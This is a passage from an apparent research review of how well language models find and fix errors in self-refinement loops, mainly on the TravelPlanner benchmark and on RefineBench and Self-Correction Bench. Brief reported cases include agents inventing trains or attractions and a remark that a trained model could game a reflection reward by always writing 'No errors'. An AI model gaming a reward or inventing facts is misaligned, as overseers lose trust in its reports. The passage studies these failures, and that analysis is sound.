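These percentages are based on few plans, as the last column shows. After four rounds, the totals for GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and random text were within two plans of each other, which is too close to show which was the best advisor. The gap between 25 requests with coded rules and 12 with GPT-4-Turbo is probably not due to chance.

Chen and colleagues describe their scores as averages of five runs. But every pass rate for complete plans in this experiment corresponds to a whole number of plans out of 180, which would rarely happen with averages. Several of their scores for the planner alone do not correspond to whole numbers of plans. The refinement results therefore look like single runs, so differences of a few plans deserve even less weight.

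The final pass rate also doesn't reflect much of what the feedback achieved. The advisors commented only on the commonsense constraints, but a solved request must also meet the hard ones, such as the budget. After four rounds with coded rules, only 39 plans met all the hard constraints, so at most 39 requests could have been solved even without any commonsense errors. It is fairer to judge the advisors on the commonsense constraints alone, so the next table converts the published rates into the number of plans, out of 180, that met all eight.

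| Source of feedback | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 58 | 92 | 98 | 101 | 107 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58 | 59 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58 | 44 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Random text | 58 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 55 |

The coded rules nearly doubled the number of good plans. When the language models were the advisors, that number never rose by more than one and ended lower than it started.

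GPT-4-Turbo's advice was still better than random text, leading to improvements in 62 plans in the first round, compared with 39. It also raised the share of individual commonsense checks passed from 82.6% to 86.9%, more than half of the gain from the coded rules, which reached 89.7%. But it added only one fully valid plan, while the coded rules added 34.

Some of those 62 plans must have lost one fault and kept another. Damage to good plans explains the rest. The net change was one plan, so full repairs and losses almost cancelled out. Since there were 122 faulty drafts and only 58 valid ones, the round must have spoiled valid drafts at about twice the rate it fully repaired faulty ones. By the break-even formula, a planner that gets 32% of its drafts right was already at the break-even point for this advisor and refiner.

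In the first round, feedback from GPT-4-Turbo made 45 plans worse, as did feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo and random text, while feedback from the coded rules made two worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of advisor error. On faulty plans, the language models failed to find the violation or reported others that had no basis, and on sound plans they reported faults that led to needless changes. The study gives no rates for these errors, so we can't tell which did more harm.

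### A repeated attraction and a short hotel stay

Chen and colleagues illustrate the loop with a toy example. The draft plan repeats an attraction on days 1 and 2 and books a hotel for fewer nights than its minimum stay. The advisor reports both faults, and the refiner replaces the day 1 attraction and chooses a hotel that allows a two-night stay. The new plan passes all eight commonsense checks.

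The repeated attraction is easier to find because the advisor only needs to notice the same name twice in a short plan. The minimum-stay violation isn't visible in the hotel's entry in the plan, so the advisor has to look up the hotel's minimum stay in the listings and compare it with the number of nights planned.

The repairs differ in the same way. Any unused attraction in the right city will work for day 1. A replacement hotel has to be in the right city and accept a short stay, and it may also have to allow pets, offer an entire room and fit the budget. If the only affordable hotel has the long minimum stay, moving the travellers fixes the commonsense error but puts the trip over budget. The advisor wouldn't report the new error, because checking the budget wasn't part of its job.

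### Faults that accurate feedback did not fix

After four rounds with coded rules, 73 of the 180 plans still broke at least one commonsense constraint. The refiner had received an accurate report of the errors each time, so the advisor can't have caused most of these failures.

The coded rules detected every faulty plan and raised no false alarms, so valid plans stayed unchanged and the counts give a rough estimate of the refiner's repair rate. In the first round, the refiner turned 34 of the 122 faulty drafts into valid plans, or 28%. If it had repaired 28% of the remaining faulty plans in each later round, 147 plans would have been valid at the end, but only 107 were. Most of the plans it failed to repair in the first round were ones it couldn't repair at all, at least with this kind of feedback.

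Later rounds made some plans worse. In the second round with coded rules, 26 plans got worse and 16 got better, although the number of fully valid plans rose by six. This can happen because a plan that goes from two faults to three counts as worse, but it was already invalid and so doesn't reduce the number of valid plans.

One likely reason is that the refiner had the same difficulties as the planner. In the original TravelPlanner experiments, GPT-4-Turbo broke the minimum-stay rule in most of the plans it wrote from the listings. Telling the model that a hotel "does not obey" the rule identifies the problem, but the model must still search the listings for a replacement, and it was bad at that kind of work. The feedback may also have been incomplete. In the published sample, each failed rule has only one reason, so a plan with two unsuitable hotels might need two rounds of feedback.

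Stechly and colleagues found that, on some puzzles, detailed criticism added little to a plain verdict of "wrong". The TravelPlanner experiment can't show whether this is also true of travel plans, because it didn't test a version in which the program gave only the verdict. The gains could come from the explanations or from the program sending faulty plans back for another attempt.

### A list of rules was not enough

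Chen and colleagues saw reason to doubt that refinement would work on TravelPlanner. They noted that earlier tests used tasks with noticeable and unambiguous errors, whereas in TravelPlanner "the glitches are hard to find due to implicit commonsense constraints". The poor results fit this prediction, but they don't confirm the explanation, because the advisor's prompt stated the constraints explicitly.

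The amount of text is a plausible alternative explanation. To check that every restaurant exists, the advisor has to search thousands of tokens of listings for each name. The same study found that GPT-3.5-Turbo planned much better with shorter listings. Increasing the number of sample plans from two to five also raised the share of its validation plans that contained something absent from the listings, from 38.8% to 49.8%. The researchers didn't run the corresponding test on the advisor, but its prompt was even longer.

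Those invented items also broke a stated rule, since TravelPlanner's standard prompt tells the planner to use only the supplied data. The planner had therefore seen the rule as well as the advisor. If 38.8% of the drafts contained an invented item, that is about 70 plans, or more than half of the 122 faulty drafts.

*RePrompt* (2024), an earlier study, comes closer to testing whether an advisor thinks of the rules itself. It describes a method that improves an agent's instructions by studying records of its past attempts. On TravelPlanner, the feedback generator had no access to correct answers or to the list of constraints. It could in principle have pointed out commonsense errors, and it sometimes touched on them in its reasoning. But it rarely turned them into feedback, and the revised instructions rarely included the feedback it did give. The study gives no detection rates, but these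 observations suggest that an advisor without a list seldom raises the rule in the first place, which is a more basic problem than the ones in the 2024 experiment.

### Using the feedback for training

Chen and colleagues also tried training the planner on feedback from the coded rules, a method they call feedback-aware fine-tuning. They generated thousands of plans for the training requests, had the program assess each one, and trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the plans paired with their assessments. For each new request, they included an assessment with eight "success" verdicts in the prompt, to steer the model towards a plan that would receive those verdicts.

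The untrained model solved none of the 180 validation requests. Ordinary training on the 45 reference plans raised the share solved to 3.9%, and feedback-aware training raised it to 8.3%, or 15 requests. The share of plans that met all the commonsense constraints was 11.1% with ordinary training and 28.9% with feedback-aware training. The feedback-aware model learned from 14,800 samples and the other from 45, so some of the gain may come from the extra plans and not from the verdicts attached to them.

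### Stronger models in 2025

GPT-4o, released between GPT-4-Turbo and the reasoning models, did worse with self-criticism. *SwarmAgentic* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the Self-Refine loop as a baseline for its own system. With GPT-4o, the share of TravelPlanner plans that met every commonsense constraint fell from 15.8% to 7.2%, and the final pass rate fell from 2.2% to 1.1%.

The same group ran the loop on scheduling tasks whose rules are stated, and the results were mixed. When finding a free slot in several people's calendars, GPT-4o scored 43% by answering directly and 63% with Self-Refine. Asking the model to reason step by step, without any feedback, gave 60%, which is most of that gain. When planning a series of meetings, Self-Refine lowered its score from 45% to 41%.

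In October 2025, another group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result in *IMAGINE*. Their planner was DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that reasons at length before it answers. Three agents shared the advisor's job, and one of them also did all of the refiner's. Two judges read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning separately, and each wrote only "Errors exist" or "No errors". If either reported errors, the third agent, a reflector that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified them and wrote a corrected plan. If both judges wrote "No errors", the original plan stood.

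Acting whenever either judge objects catches more faulty plans but also flags more sound ones. Suppose each judge catches 60% of faulty plans and wrongly objects to 20% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 84% of the faulty plans but objects to 36% of the sound ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the reflector leaves sound plans alone when a judge wrongly objects.

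The next table gives the results on the 1,000 test requests, including a small model, Qwen3-8B, that the group later trained.

| System | All commonsense constraints met (%) | All hard constraints met (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 55.2 | 62.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with judges and reflector | 60.3 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 10.7 | 21.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to reflect | 14.6 | 24.0 | 8.3 |
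| Qwen3-8B, trained on the system's records | 56.9 | 62.2 | 38.6 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 86.9 | 82.7 |

With the review stage, the system solved 58 more requests in a thousand, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. It produced 51 more plans that met the commonsense constraints, equal to about one in nine of the plans that had broken one. DeepSeek-R1 benefited even though it started from a much higher pass rate than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the judges and reflector must have been considerably more reliable as a team than the advisor and refiner of 2024.

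It is less clear that criticism produced the gain. The reflector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a different model from the planner and wrote a new plan itself, so some of the improvement could come from its own skill at travel planning. A fair test would compare the system with one that sent randomly chosen plans to the same reflector, much as the 2024 experiment used random feedback. Zhang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor how often the judges were right. They do report that the review stage brought no advantage on easy three-day trips, as the break-even formula would predict if DeepSeek-R1 already got most of those right.

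Training improved results far more than review did. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system on 4,150 requests and trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the system's reasoning, reflections and plans. They then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score came from TravelPlanner's coded rules, plus half a point if the model included a reflection. The resulting model solved 82.7% of the requests, nearly twice as many as the system that produced its training data.

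Its success doesn't show that the model had become good at finding errors in its own plans. As training continued, its plans improved and its reflections increasingly concluded that there were no errors, but better first drafts would produce the same pattern. The reward for reflecting also didn't depend on what the reflection contained, so the model could have earned the half point by writing "No errors" every time.

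### Runs with the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison of feedback sources with 2026 models. The closest test is a set of baselines in *AutoRefine*, which used GPT-5.6-terra on the same 180 validation requests, though the agent had to collect its own information. The agent solved 34.4% of the requests with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use. It solved the same share with Reflexion, which has the agent write down lessons between attempts, but the average number of responses per request tripled from 26 to 78. With the two methods combined, it solved 37.2%, or five more requests.

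This agent reflected on its own work without a separate advisor, and it never received the benchmark's verdicts. A much stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo thus gained little or nothing from extra rounds of unaided reflection. Yet the same model reached 80.6% when the researchers gave it, in advance, rules and procedures drawn from scored attempts at the training requests. So its score with Reflexion can't have been low simply because the model was unable to write valid plans.

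Older models show a similar pattern on another benchmark, which uses Chinese cities and judges qualities such as route and pacing as well as compliance. In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Reflexion did not significantly improve results overall. It somewhat improved visit lengths and the grouping of nearby sights but worsened the use of time. On the hardest requests in one set, 10.4% of the attractions that GPT-4o mini recommended with ReAct were not in the database, and adding Reflexion raised this to 13.5%. They suggest that as requirements increase, long intermediate reasoning clutters the model's context and leads it to invent things.

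Even with accurate feedback, results can depend heavily on the model. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports a test on 50 validation requests in which the planner received the evaluation program's message about each check. Qwen3-4B, a small model, ended with a valid plan for 16% of the requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 90%. Both usually identified which of the traveller's requirements a plan had to meet (84% and 86%), but the small model usually couldn't produce a plan that satisfied everything at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would probably solve many of these requests on its first attempt, so the 90% doesn't show how much the feedback helped. Still, the result suggests that the refiner's limit in 2024, when accurate reports still left 73 plans broken, had more to do with GPT-4-Turbo than with travel planning itself.

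## Finding errors and fixing errors tested separately

When a revision loop fails, its final score doesn't show which agent caused the failure. The 2024 TravelPlanner experiment, for instance, didn't establish how often its language-model advisors missed an error or reported one that wasn't there. Researchers can find out by testing finding errors and fixing them separately, using plans whose errors they already know.

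*Revisiting the Travel Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (May 2026) divides travel planning into five stages: extracting constraints, using tools, writing the plan, identifying errors and correcting them. Each stage receives correct inputs, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next. The study describes two failure patterns, in which a model flags a sound plan (excessive sensitivity) or sticks with a wrong choice (persistence). Several other experiments on parts of this process help explain both patterns.

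### Judging finished plans

In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge whether finished plans were valid. They used TravelPlanner and two tasks of their own. In course planning, each class must get one room that is big enough and that no other class is using at the same time. In fitness planning, a plan lists exercises that must suit the user's equipment and free time.

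| Task | Rules | GPT-4o correct (%) | DeepSeek-V2.5 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Some stated, some unstated | 45.5 | 48.9 |
| Courses (is the timetable workable?) | Stated | 51.5–58.3 | 54.3–56.8 |
| Fitness | Stated | 84.0 | 82.0 |

The travel set was balanced between valid and invalid plans, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of *d*, the share of faulty plans the advisor flags, and 1 − *f*, the share of sound plans it leaves alone. At 50% accuracy, *d* equals *f*, so the advisor flags sound and faulty plans at the same rate and sends the refiner a random selection. The break-even point is then *r* / (*r* + *b*), which depends only on the refiner. That fits the 2024 experiment, where feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well as random text.

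Li and colleagues give the unstated rules as one cause of the travel result, but the models were also poor judges of course timetables, whose rules are all explicit. Always giving the more common verdict on the timetables would have scored at least 50%, and neither model did much better. The models judged fitness plans better, probably because those plans have fewer rules that interact. The fitness scores are also harder to interpret, because an advisor that approved everything would score 84% if 84% of the plans were valid.

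In another part of the course test, the models judged whether a workable timetable also filled the rooms well enough. GPT-4o was right 3% to 14% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% to 98%. Scores this far from 50% in both directions suggest that each model gave nearly the same answer every time, largely regardless of the plan.

Comparing two travel plans was not much easier than judging one. GPT-4o picked the plan that satisfied more of the rules in 55% of comparisons, and DeepSeek-V2.5 did so in 58%.

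Li and colleagues distinguish three reasons why models break constraints. A model may fail to detect that a rule exists, as when it plans two visits to the same attraction. It may recognise the rule but fail to follow it, as when DeepSeek exceeded a stated limit on exercise time. Or the rule may be global, so that each choice affects many others, as in the course timetables. Writing the rule down helps directly only with the first.

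### Knowing a requirement and applying it

Before their May 2026 study, Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested some of the stages in *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, a workshop paper for the AI conference AAAI. They first had models list the constraints in TravelPlanner requests. GPT-4o got 99.89% of them right and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got 99.78%. The few mistakes involved confusing wording, such as a request for rooms that were "neither shared nor subject to visitor restrictions" and also private.

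These are the stated requirements, from a short fixed list. ChinaTravel, a benchmark of trips in China, reports that requests written by real people were much harder when models had to interpret open-ended wishes. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that a model would think of a requirement the traveller left out.

In the next test, the models had to apply the requirements they could list well. They received accommodation listings for the cities a request might involve and had to select every place with the right room type and house rules, but could ignore the budget and the minimum stay. In one version the requirements appeared only in the wording of the request, and in the other the researchers also supplied them as explicit labels. The table pools the selections from all requests.

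| Model | Requirements labelled? | Suitable places selected (%) | Selections that were suitable (%) | Requests with a perfect list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 24 | 73 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 30 | 76 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | No | 29 | 65 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Yes | 55 | 76 | 24 |

Even with the labels, GPT-4o missed 70% of the suitable places, and about a quarter of the places it chose were unsuitable. Both models left out more suitable places than they included unsuitable ones, which Zhang and colleagues call a conservative strategy. The labels contained only information already in the request, yet they roughly doubled the number of perfect lists. So a model that can extract a requirement when asked may still overlook it while doing another task.

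Both agents in a revision loop need this skill. A refiner that overlooks most of the suitable places may conclude that nothing can replace a hotel that doesn't allow pets, or choose another unsuitable one. An advisor that misreads listings in the same way would reject many acceptable hotels. But the advisor's false-alarm rate would probably be lower than these figures suggest, because checking one named hotel is easier than searching a long list.

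Writing a complete plan was harder still. Zhang and colleagues collected published results for models that received all the listings and only had to write the plan. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview satisfied every constraint on 1.67% and 10% of requests respectively, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. Zhang and colleagues also tested Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for long research tasks, which had to use search tools as well as write the plan. It delivered a plan for 95% of the requests, but none of the plans met every constraint. All these models are old by now, but the gap between 99.9% for reading the stated requirements and 10% at best for satisfying every constraint is too wide for misread requests to explain.

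The workshop paper also remarks that Reflexion does not significantly improve travel planning and may make results worse. This claim comes from its review of earlier methods, not from a new experiment.

### Stated conflicts and missing information

None of these tests compares stated and unstated problems on otherwise similar tasks. *Agent Planning Benchmark*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, comes closer, though most of its tasks are unrelated to travel. It contains 4,209 planning problems from 22 fields. The researchers created 400 of these by making solvable tasks impossible, so that the right response was to refuse.

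In one group, the request stated the obstacle. The user might ask the agent to press a button only if a security check succeeded, and add that the server running the check was down. In another group, the request relied on information the agent didn't have and couldn't look up, such as the name of "the specific restaurant we discussed in the morning meeting". The user didn't mention that the information was missing, so the agent had to notice.

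All twelve models refused tasks with stated conflicts more often than tasks with missing information, at average rates of 72% and 33%. The rates were 80% and 40% for GPT-5, 72% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 77% and 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the smallest gap. When the models didn't refuse, they tended to replace the missing information with an assumption.

This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a problem matters, but it probably exaggerates the effect. In the stated conflicts, the request was supposed to say outright that the task couldn't be completed without the missing tool or data, so models could refuse without working out the conflict themselves. The models were also planning rather than reviewing a draft, and an advisor whose only job is to look for problems might do better.

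### When criticism damages a correct plan

*Agent Planning Benchmark* also tested refinement on six open models in two situations. In *holistic planning*, the model writes a complete plan before any steps are carried out. In *step-wise planning*, the model is given a task already under way, with the results of the earlier steps, and chooses the next step.

The model either reviewed its own answer or received comments from a critic. Each method was tested with and without a list of six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task incomplete, violating a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool and inventing facts. The table shows the average change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

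| Method | Holistic planning (23% correct at first) | Step-wise planning (71% correct at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| Self-review with the error list | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Critic | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Critic with the error list | +30.8 | +4.7 |

The largest gain was in holistic planning, where InternVL3.5-241B went from 22% to 60% with the critic and the list. The largest loss was in step-wise planning, where the smaller InternVL3.5-30B fell from 60% to 43% when it reviewed its own answers with the list. Comments from the critic never lowered a model's score in either situation.

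Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to step-wise planning itself, where the model already has feedback from earlier steps and only a short decision to make, so further reflection can lead it to change a good answer. A simpler explanation is that step-wise planning starts from a higher score, which leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. If self-review without the list fixed 9% of wrong answers and spoiled 15% of right ones in both kinds of planning, it would add about 3.5 points in holistic planning and subtract about 8 in step-wise planning, close to the actual results. The true rates are unlikely to be identical in two such different tasks, but the higher starting score alone could account for much of the loss.

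The error list helped a lot in holistic planning, although it named no specific rule. It may have led the models to check for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an unfinished part of the task. However, a language model scored the plans using the list's six categories, so some of the gain could come from plans that fit the scoring better.

The benchmark's example of *over-correction*, in which a needless revision damages a correct answer, is the task about early predictions of AI. Because the critic called for efficiency, the plan lost the necessary step of extracting the figures from the sources before averaging them. Without that step, the refiner treated a prediction of 5 to 15 years as 10.

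This differs a little from the false alarms in the 2024 TravelPlanner experiment, where advisors reported violations that didn't exist. The critic here asked for an improvement that the task didn't require. A travel advisor could make the same mistake by suggesting that the traveller save half an hour by going straight from the museum to the airport. If her suitcase is still at the guesthouse, she needs the detour, even though the plan gave no reason for it. Steps that exist because of an unstated rule are probably the easiest to mistake for waste.

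### Persistence in a wrong choice

In the opposite failure, a model keeps a choice despite good evidence that it is wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a travel agent that chose a destination city and then searched there for a private room where parties were allowed, as the user had requested. The searches showed that the city had none, but the agent didn't go back and choose another city. The same agent could correct smaller mistakes, so the difficulty was in undoing an early decision that much of the plan depended on.

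An advisor could identify this fault correctly and the plan might still fail. The fix is to choose another city, which also means new transport, restaurants and attractions, but a refiner told "this room doesn't allow parties" would naturally look for another room. In the 2024 experiment, the refiner was instructed to change only what caused the problem. This instruction protects the good parts of a plan, but it also makes the refiner less likely to rebuild the plan around a different city. Making the refiner more or less cautious may therefore not prevent both unnecessary changes and incomplete fixes.

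Other travel agents sometimes fail to correct even small mistakes. *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a study of personalised travel planning, checked 180 runs by hand. After calling a tool in the wrong format or with the wrong details, agents sometimes ignored the resulting error and repeated the call until the run failed.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* measured something similar with 300 tasks in which an important tool returned an error and a substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and retried the broken tool in only 0.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in 44.3% and retried in 24.3%. An error message is a very obvious sign of a fault, so these retries are failures to act on evidence rather than failures to detect a problem. Gemini 3 Pro's low retry rate suggests that newer models may be less likely to keep trying a broken tool, at least when a substitute is readily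 available.

### From separate stages to a full loop

Multiplying an advisor's detection rate by a refiner's repair rate predicts the loop's performance only if detection and repair are independent. Suppose an advisor identifies 70% of faults, and a refiner corrects 60% of faults when told exactly what is wrong. If detection and repair are independent, the loop repairs 42% of faults. If the refiner can fix every fault the advisor misses, the loop repairs just 30%. If the refiner can fix only faults that the advisor finds, the loop repairs 60%. Travel plans may be closer to the higher figure, because a repeated museum is easy to find and replace, while a minimum-stay violation is hard to find and fix.

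Testing a refiner only on accurate error reports also doesn't show whether it would ignore a false one, and the harm from false alarms depends on this. An advisor may find the right error but not describe a usable repair. In a set of mathematics tasks, *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) found that models that correctly identified an error often followed it with suggestions that were vague or didn't fit the rest of the solution. A test that scores only the location of the error would count these cases as successes.

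Unlike a stage with fixed inputs, a complete loop can also gather new information. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a system that looks for the cause of a plan's failure and can then search again while correcting the plan. In one example, a user asked for a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing that included a train between 6:00 and 7:00 and a visit to the Keyan Scenic Area. The draft had the traveller arrive at Keyan at 17:35, although it closed at 17:00, and allowed 50 minutes for a visit that needed at least two and a half hours.

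The diagnosis traced the trouble to the train search, which had returned a shortened list with a single departure, at 16:30. The agent had invented a 6:40 train to satisfy the request. A refiner with only the original search results might have tried to rearrange the day. The correction pass instead made eight new tool calls, searched for trains again and rebuilt both days, and the plan's score rose from 0.188 to 0.875. One success doesn't show how often the method works, but it does show that a poor correction score in a test without tools can underestimate a refiner that can look things up.

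A good correction score can also overstate the practical benefit. In another part of *Agent Planning Benchmark*, three models wrote plans, revised them once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, and then carried out both versions in simulated environments. On 200 tasks from one environment, τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans judged correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The other two models also improved much more in plan correctness than in execution.

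An agent can recover from a flawed plan while carrying it out, or execute a sound one badly, so the two scores needn't rise and fall together. The advisor in this test was also told not to leak hidden information to the refiner, which implies that it had the unusual advantage of seeing material that an ordinary advisor wouldn't have.

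## Whether hints or a fresh reader help a model find faults

An advisor can miss a fault because it never considers the rule. It can also consider the rule and still not flag the fault, perhaps because it is reviewing its own work. Hints should help with the first problem and a separate reader with the second. Researchers have tested both, though not on travel plans.

### Answers marked against a hidden checklist

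*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Many are real exam questions, such as essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions on what a good answer contains, and the model doesn't normally see the checklist.

Language models drafted most of the checklists from a reference answer, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of the items in a sample. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against every item, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. TravelPlanner's macro pass rate is equally strict and lowers scores in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers satisfied 72.5% of the items on average, but only 29.5% of the answers passed.

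After its first answer, the model has four chances to revise, under one of three settings.

- With *no hints*, the prompt asks it to keep refining, or to stop if it sees nothing left to improve.
- With *partial hints*, it gets feedback on half of the checklist and must work out the rest.
- With *full feedback*, it learns every item that its latest answer failed, in the form "The response should ...". This is guided refinement.

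The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After four revisions, no hints | After four revisions, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Models barely improved their answers when they revised without help. On average, they chose to stop after three or four turns, although most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning on its second turn than on its first. In one example, its third turn only confirmed that the existing solution was consistent, without trying another approach. Its pass rate hardly changed, but revision made its answers worse in a way that the pass rate doesn't show, as the share of checklist items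 it satisfied fell from 44.8% to 34.5%.

Full feedback greatly improved the stronger models' results, and 11 of the 34 models finished above 90%. DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model of 70 billion parameters or more to do so, although Lee and colleagues write that most did. GPT-4.1 picked out the failed items and scored the revisions, so part of the gain could come from fitting the revisions to its particular judgements. Its judgements matched those of human experts in 90% of a sample.

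GPT-5's lower score of 79% is probably due to the length limit rather than a failure to follow good advice. The researchers capped each reply at 10,000 tokens, and GPT-5 likely sometimes used them up on reasoning before it had written an answer. Its final answers satisfied 81.1% of the checklist items on average, barely more than the 79% that passed outright, so the failed answers must have satisfied only about a tenth of their items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers satisfied about 70%.

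Newer models still differ widely in how well they act on accurate reports. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct reports of the writing rules they had broken, such as an exact word count, for up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with a valid text 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, Qwen3.7 Plus 69.0%, and the small Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%.

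Some of those texts were valid from the start, so the researchers also had different models revise identical drafts. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B finished 42 to 77 points ahead of three other small models. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word. For the strongest models, then, repair is nearly solved when the rules are stated and the reports are exact, so the main remaining question is whether models can detect faults.

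### The checklist without the verdicts

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist without saying which items their answers had failed. This resembles the 2024 TravelPlanner experiment, where the advisor received a list of the commonsense constraints and had to find the violations itself. The next table shows the percentage of answers that passed after one revision and after four.

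| Model | No hints | Whole checklist | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one revision | 30.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four revisions | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one revision | 4.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, four revisions | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

In the first revision, the list of criteria alone helped nearly as much as a correct report of the failures. The report made more difference later, when the models working from the list had mostly stopped improving. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. More specifically, much of what the models lacked may have been the criteria, since they could find and repair many of the faults unaided once they had the list.

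Surprisingly, a list helped a lot here but little in the TravelPlanner experiment. Newer models can't fully explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B also comes from 2024. One difference is that fewer than 5% of Llama's first answers passed, so a needless revision could spoil very few of them, while about a third of the TravelPlanner drafts already met every commonsense constraint. The RefineBench list items also refer to the particular problem, and some contain part of the solution.

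The experiment also has the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in *Self-Refine*. The model received the criteria only after its first answer, so the gain may come from the criteria rather than the revision.

Partial hints are a closer match to an advisor with an incomplete list of rules. When models received feedback on half of the checklist, they addressed those points accurately but still struggled with the others. Similarly, telling a travel advisor to check budgets, room types and repeated restaurants may not make it any more likely to check where the traveller's car is.

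Hints can also hurt if they are unreliable. *RefineBench* took its hints from a checked list, but the models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) used their own guesses about where the error was. With these guesses, GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of errors, down from 26.8%, and a Claude model corrected 12.8%, down from 29.1%. Wrong guesses may have drawn attention away from the real error.

### How a hidden checklist differs from common sense

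A hidden checklist resembles a set of unstated rules because it judges an answer by requirements the question doesn't mention. One statistics problem asks for a proof or counterexample for each of six claims. Its checklist also requires the answer to verify that every counterexample meets the conditions of the claim. A lecturer would expect this without asking, much as a traveller expects her flight to leave from the city she is in.

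Other items test for correct answers or stated rules. An ecology problem lists eight groupings of species and traits and asks for the three correct ones in ascending order. One checklist item names the right choice (1, 4 and 8), so a model that fails it lacks knowledge of biology, and a model shown the item is given the answer. Another item checks for ascending order, which the question already requested. The published scores combine these items with those on unstated expectations, so they can't show how often a model overlooked an expectation it would have recognised at once.

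The commonsense constraints of a travel plan apply to every trip, so someone can write a rule once, such as the one about flying out and driving home, and use it on many plans. The 9,898 items in *RefineBench* belong to individual problems, and few of them would help with other problems.

People don't need professional training to know that a traveller can't drive a car she left at home. The low unaided scores on bar exams and university mathematics therefore probably exaggerate how often an advisor would fail to think of a travel rule. The law problems provide slight evidence for this. Unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on them by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, well above their overall gains. Bar essays follow conventions that appear in many textbooks and model answers, and the models may have recalled some of them on a second reading. But there were only 142 law problems,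 so these gains amount to about 11 and 7 extra passes.

### The same error in two places

The second remedy is to have somebody else read the draft. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models overlook errors because the errors appear in their own words. It puts the same error either in the model's own partial reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. The simplest examples are statements like "1 + 1 = 3". Harder ones are mathematics solutions containing either a planted mistake or one that a language model actually made.

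Because the error is the same, a model that corrects it in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it. Tsui defines the *blind-spot rate* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, meaning how often it reached the right final answer, was 99.7% when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind-spot rate on those questions was therefore 57%. A rate of zero would mean that accuracy was the same wherever the error appeared.

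Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot rate was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to. Tsui traces this to training examples, which rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

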